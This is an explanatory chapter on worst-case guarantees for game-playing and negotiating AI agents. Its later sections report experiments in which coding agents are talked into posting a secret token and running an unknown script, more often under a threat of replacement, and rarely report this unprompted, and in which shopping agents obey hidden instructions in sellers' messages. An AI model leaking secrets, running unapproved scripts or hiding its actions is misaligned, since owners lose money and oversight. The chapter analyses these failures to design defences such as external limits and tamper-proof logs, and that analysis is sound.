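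An owner who expects to have the weaker agent can give it a stricter limit than the true one. Suppose again that the seller has a cost of 60, and that its agent reaches a deal whenever the buyer's value is above the agent's limit but gets only 12 per cent of the difference between the two, about what Gemini 2.5 Flash got from o3. If every buyer value from 50 to 150 is equally likely, the seller gains an average of 4.9 with a limit of 60. Raising the limit to 102 reduces the chance of a deal from 90 to 48 per cent but increases the average gain to 21.5, which is slightly more than the best single offer earns, and the worst case is still 0.

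## When the guarantee does not hold

A maximin strategy guarantees a payoff only in the game the agent has solved. Suppose the opponent in the running example has a third action that the designer overlooked, which pays the agent −3 in row 1 and 0 in row 2. If the agent still plays row 1 two times in five, it averages −1.2 against this action instead of the 0.2 it relies on. If the designer had included the action, the security level would have been −0.5, which the agent reaches by playing row 1 one time in six.

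Few designers would miss a column in a table this small, but they face the same problem when a game is too large to solve exactly, when several counterparts can act together, or when a counterpart can do things that no payoff table lists, such as persuading the agent to abandon its strategy.

### Strong play that is far from secure

Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, according to Jeary and Turrini. Developers therefore solve a smaller game that groups similar hands and similar bets, and translate the solution back. If the smaller game has only half-pot and full-pot bets, the program has to treat a bet of 70 per cent of the pot as one or the other. The resulting strategy is only close to an equilibrium. It guarantees only its payoff against the best reply in the full game, and nobody can compute that reply exactly for a game of this size.

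Researchers can still train an attacker against the strategy and measure how much it wins. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) explains that this gives a lower bound on the strategy's exploitability. A failed attack proves little, because a better one may exist.

Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so a maximin player that takes black and white equally often would win at least half its games against anyone. KataGo learns by playing against itself. Idealised versions of this training provably approach an equilibrium, but in practice a program may never play an opponent that could expose its mistakes.

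The attacker was a neural network trained against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see the network's weights. It used less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. KataGo's win rate was therefore at least 47 percentage points below what a maximin player would have secured. More search reduced the attacker's win rate, but it still won 72 per cent of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move.

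The attacker loses to amateurs but beats KataGo, a Go program that beats professionals. It lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones, and KataGo does not detect the danger until it has lost the whole ring. Human experts learned to use this tactic without a computer's help and beat several superhuman programs with it. A program's record against good players is therefore weak evidence of its worst-case performance.

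Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. KataGo's developer had already applied the first, adding positions from the known attack to the program's training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which a defender and an attacker took turns to improve. For the third, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the original type caused the weakness. The table shows how often new attackers won. The 27 per cent figure comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

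| Defence | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attack positions, December 2023 version | New type | 512 | 91% |
| Known attack positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Known attack positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Known attack positions, May 2024 version | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
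| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, newly trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Not every row shows a program falling below its security level. A copy of KataGo would win half its games against KataGo, so an opponent's win rate of 27 or 42 per cent gives no useful lower bound on exploitability. It still reveals a weakness, because a player that loses to amateurs should almost never beat a superhuman program.

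Each defence increased the computing power needed for an attack. Training against one fixed attack took little computing power and worked well, but slightly different rings fooled the program again. The newly trained attacker in the table needed less than 5 per cent of the computing power used on the defender. In the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them, which limited how many kinds of attack the defender could practise on. Tseng and colleagues suggest ways to generate varied attacks with less computing, training methods that maintain a population of opponents, and defenders that keep learning after release. In their January 2025 revision, they still report no defence that withstood a newly trained attacker.

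*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (September 2026) reports similar evidence from the card game Legends of Code and Magic. Programs that were closely matched against each other ended up 28 points apart when each played an opponent trained to beat it. The experiment trained only one such opponent per program, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

These attacks require many games against a program that stays the same. A shopping agent that thousands of sellers can approach gives attackers that opportunity. In a game as small as Leduc hold'em, an agent's developer could calculate its worst case in advance, as CS-RNR does with its certificates. That calculation is impractical in Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, and in a marketplace, which has no fixed number of them.

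### More than two players

With three players, even an exact equilibrium strategy may guarantee an agent much less than its equilibrium payoff. Suppose an agent and two counterparts, B and C, each choose heads or tails. If all three match, nobody pays anything. Otherwise, the odd one out pays 1 to each of the others. The game is zero-sum, and everyone tossing a fair coin is an equilibrium that gives each player an average of 0. The table shows the agent's average payoff.

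| What B and C do | Agent plays heads | Agent plays tails | Agent tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both play heads | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Both play tails | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| One plays each side | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each tosses its own coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both follow one shared toss | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If B and C always choose the same side, together they win 1 per round from an agent that keeps to its equilibrium strategy. The agent has no safer strategy, because if it favours one side, it averages less than −1 when B and C both choose the other. Its security level is therefore −1, although the equilibrium pays 0.

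The agent can do better than −1 unless B and C can coordinate. If they play heads every time, the agent can notice this and get 0 by playing heads too. As long as B and C choose independently, some reply averages at least 0, whatever probabilities they use. But if they both base their choices on a shared coin toss that the agent cannot see, the agent averages −1 whatever it does, and watching them for longer does not help.

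Under von Neumann's theorem, the most an agent can guarantee itself equals the least its opponent can hold it to. That equality fails here for the same reason. When B and C choose independently, the agent can guarantee only −1, but B and C cannot hold it below 0. When B and C share a toss, they act as one opponent and can hold the agent to −1, so the two values are equal again. Two copies of the same program could share a toss without exchanging messages, by computing it from the time of day and a key that both hold.

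The agent can also pick the wrong equilibrium. Everyone playing heads is an equilibrium, and so is everyone playing tails. If the agent plays heads while B and C play tails, it loses 2. In a two-player zero-sum game, this kind of mismatch does not reduce the agent's payoff.

Poker programs have done well with more than two players even without the guarantee. Pluribus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built, beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em in 2019. Its results show that it can win money from strong players who each play for themselves, but they don't limit what it could lose to colluders who share their cards. Pluribus developed its strategy by playing against copies of itself. With more than two players, such training need not lead to an equilibrium, and even an equilibrium strategy would not have guaranteed a payoff.

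A poker player can still guarantee a limit on losses by folding every hand. At a six-player table, each player posts half a big blind once and a full big blind once every six hands, so a player who always folds loses at most a quarter of a big blind per hand on average, even if the other five collude. Jeary and Turrini note that nobody has settled which strategy to call optimal even in very small zero-sum games with several players. They suggest that their two-player baseline, the worst-case payoff of the agent's own starting strategy, could be used in those games too.

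In negotiations among several parties, a saboteur can do damage without pushing anyone below their security level. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had the same five language-model agents negotiate 20 projects in a row. A deal covered five issues and needed four of the five votes. One agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. An honest agent could always secure its no-deal payoff by rejecting anything worse. But if the saboteur voted against a deal, a single refusal from an honest agent would block it.

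In the main experiment, after five negotiations, the honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest trust score in at least 82.5 per cent of their assessments. Yet agents that received these scores without advice on using them failed to agree in 47 to 64.5 per cent of negotiations, even though there was always a deal that suited all four honest parties. Some turned down an acceptable deal because they hoped for a better one. Others saw that the saboteur would vote against the deal and assumed it would fail, although the four honest votes were enough to pass it.

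Advice on how to use the trust scores helped one model considerably. In groups with one hard bargainer, Grok 4.1 Fast reached a deal in 45.5 per cent of negotiations without scores and in 68.5 per cent with scores and advice. With random scores and the same advice, it reached a deal in 55.5 per cent, a rise that could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged its counterparts more accurately than Grok but gained at most 16 points. For these agents, caution towards everybody was a bigger obstacle to a deal than failing to identify the hard bargainer.

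### Moves that the payoff table leaves out

Some counterparts can change the game by blocking some of the agent's actions. In the running example, an opponent that could block either row would cut the agent's guarantee from 0.2 to −1. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tests this kind of adversary against agents that learned poker and other games through self-play. The agents proved brittle, and further training did not repair the damage. Blocking carefully chosen actions was 2.2 times as effective as blocking random ones in a version of Leduc poker with 50 states, and 4.8 times as effective in one with 5,531.

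A more common problem for agents that run on language models is that a counterpart can write to them and persuade them to depart from their chosen strategy. The maximin calculation assumes that the agent will play that strategy. Suppose a counterpart in the running example always plays column 2 and talks the agent into row 1 in 15 per cent of rounds. The agent gets −1 in those rounds and averages 0.2 in the rest, so its overall average falls to 0.02, even though the game was solved correctly and the counterpart used only a column that was already in the table.

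In a preliminary experiment run as an internal hackathon, the software company AE Studio tested how far other agents can talk a coding agent into breaking its instructions. According to 24 Канал's *Исследование показало, как ИИ-агенты раскрывают секреты под давлением других ботов* (2026), nine agents had to repair a faulty pricing service while keeping an access token secret. They could ask for help on a message board with 24 other bots. The bots had the solution, but to get it, an agent first had to post the token and run an installation script.

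In 181 runs with these conditions, agents posted the token in 15 per cent and ran the script in 24 per cent. On ordinary help boards, they posted the token in 2 per cent of runs and never ran a script. When AE Studio told agents that this was their last attempt and that another model would replace them if they failed, 34 per cent ran the script, compared with 19 per cent of agents without the threat. Udinmwen (2026), in *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts*, rounds this up to a doubling.

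Leakage varied widely between models. GPT-6.1-Sol did not reveal the token in any of its 50 runs, while two cheaper models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3, accounted for much of the leakage. With only 50 runs, GPT-6.1-Sol's true leak rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent, which would matter for an agent that regularly deals with many strangers.

Owners would often not have found out that their agent had run a script. Agents volunteered this in only 15 of 117 cases, though they admitted it in 109 when asked directly. The 117 cases must include other versions of the test, because fewer than 50 of them came from the 181 runs.

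Microsoft researchers had found similar differences between models a year earlier in Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market where agents that shop for customers deal with agents that sell for businesses. Some sellers falsely claimed credentials or popularity, and others hid instructions to the buyer's agent in their messages. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all these attacks. GPT-4o and two smaller models sent all their payments to the manipulative sellers when the messages contained hidden instructions.

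One refusal may not be enough if the counterpart can keep talking. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) simulated a month on a social network with thousands of language-model agents and found that agents violated privacy more often in conversations of several turns than in single exchanges. A developer who tests an agent with one message at a time will therefore tend to underestimate how much private information it reveals.

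A leak can hurt an agent even when its formal guarantee still holds. The seller in the bargaining examples has a cost of 60. If a buyer learns this figure, it can offer 61 and refuse everything else. The seller still gets at least its security level of 0, but it loses nearly all of the gain it might have bargained for. The bargaining game does not include the loss from a stolen access token, because the thief can use the token after the negotiation is over.

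### Limits in separate software

A developer can enforce the guarantee with separate software instead of relying on the model. The model still decides what to offer, buy or write, but the software checks every action before it takes effect. It can block a price beyond the reservation price, a payment above the budget or to an unapproved recipient, or a message that contains a listed secret. Because the software applies fixed rules and takes no input from the counterpart, a persuasive message cannot change the result.

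The worst case now has to include the agent's own behaviour. If *P* is the set of strategies that the program permits, the owner is sure of

min over *s* in *P* of ( min over *t* of *u*(*s*, *t*) ).

In the running example, the program could let the model choose any probability for row 1 from 27 to 60 per cent, and then draw the row itself. The expected payoff would be at least −0.2 even if the opponent dictated the model's every choice. Narrowing the range to exactly 40 per cent would restore the full guarantee of 0.2, but would leave the model nothing to decide.

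Spending limits work in the same way, provided that they cap the total. Suppose an agent may spend up to 10 on each purchase, and 15 per cent of dishonest sellers get the full 10 and give nothing in return. The agent loses an average of 1.5 for each dishonest seller that approaches it. Sellers can come back under new names, so 200 approaches would cost about 300. An additional limit of 100 per day keeps the daily loss to at most 100, however many approaches there are. A dishonest seller could still use up the day's budget and prevent the agent from buying anything useful.

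Secrets are easier to protect if the agent never has them. 24 Канал reports that the researchers recommend storing keys outside the environment where an autonomous agent works. The coding agent could, for example, send its requests to another program that adds the token and forwards only approved requests. A bot on a message board then couldn't persuade the agent to post the token. The agent's actions would also need to be recorded in a log it cannot edit, because the agents in the test rarely reported their own mistakes.

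None of this prevents harm that stays within the limits. Software that blocks sales below 60 will still let a buyer talk the seller down from 105 to 61. It can check that a price is within the limit, but not whether the goods exist or match their description. It also can't force a deal through against a saboteur like the one in Sarker and colleagues' negotiations, who did damage by preventing agreements.

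Limits on disclosure leave a larger gap, because an agent can reveal a fact without copying it. A filter that looks for the number 60 will miss a seller who writes that it paid five dozen. The agent may also work out a secret that nobody gave it. OODA Loop's *The agent didn’t leak anything. It just figured something out* describes an agent that compares a banker's calendar with the legal team's, correctly infers that an unannounced deal is under way, and mentions it in a briefing to somebody who should not know. The agent is allowed to read both calendars and opens no confidential document, so checking each action separately finds nothing wrong. Stricter rules about who may receive the agent's messages would reduce the risk but would also block many harmless messages.

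The list of limits is a model of the game, and its designer can leave something out. In AE Studio's test, agents ran the unknown script more often than they posted the token. A developer who had guarded only against posting the token would have missed the more frequent failure. A script that runs with the agent's permissions can do anything the agent's account can do, which may include switching off checks that run on the same machine.
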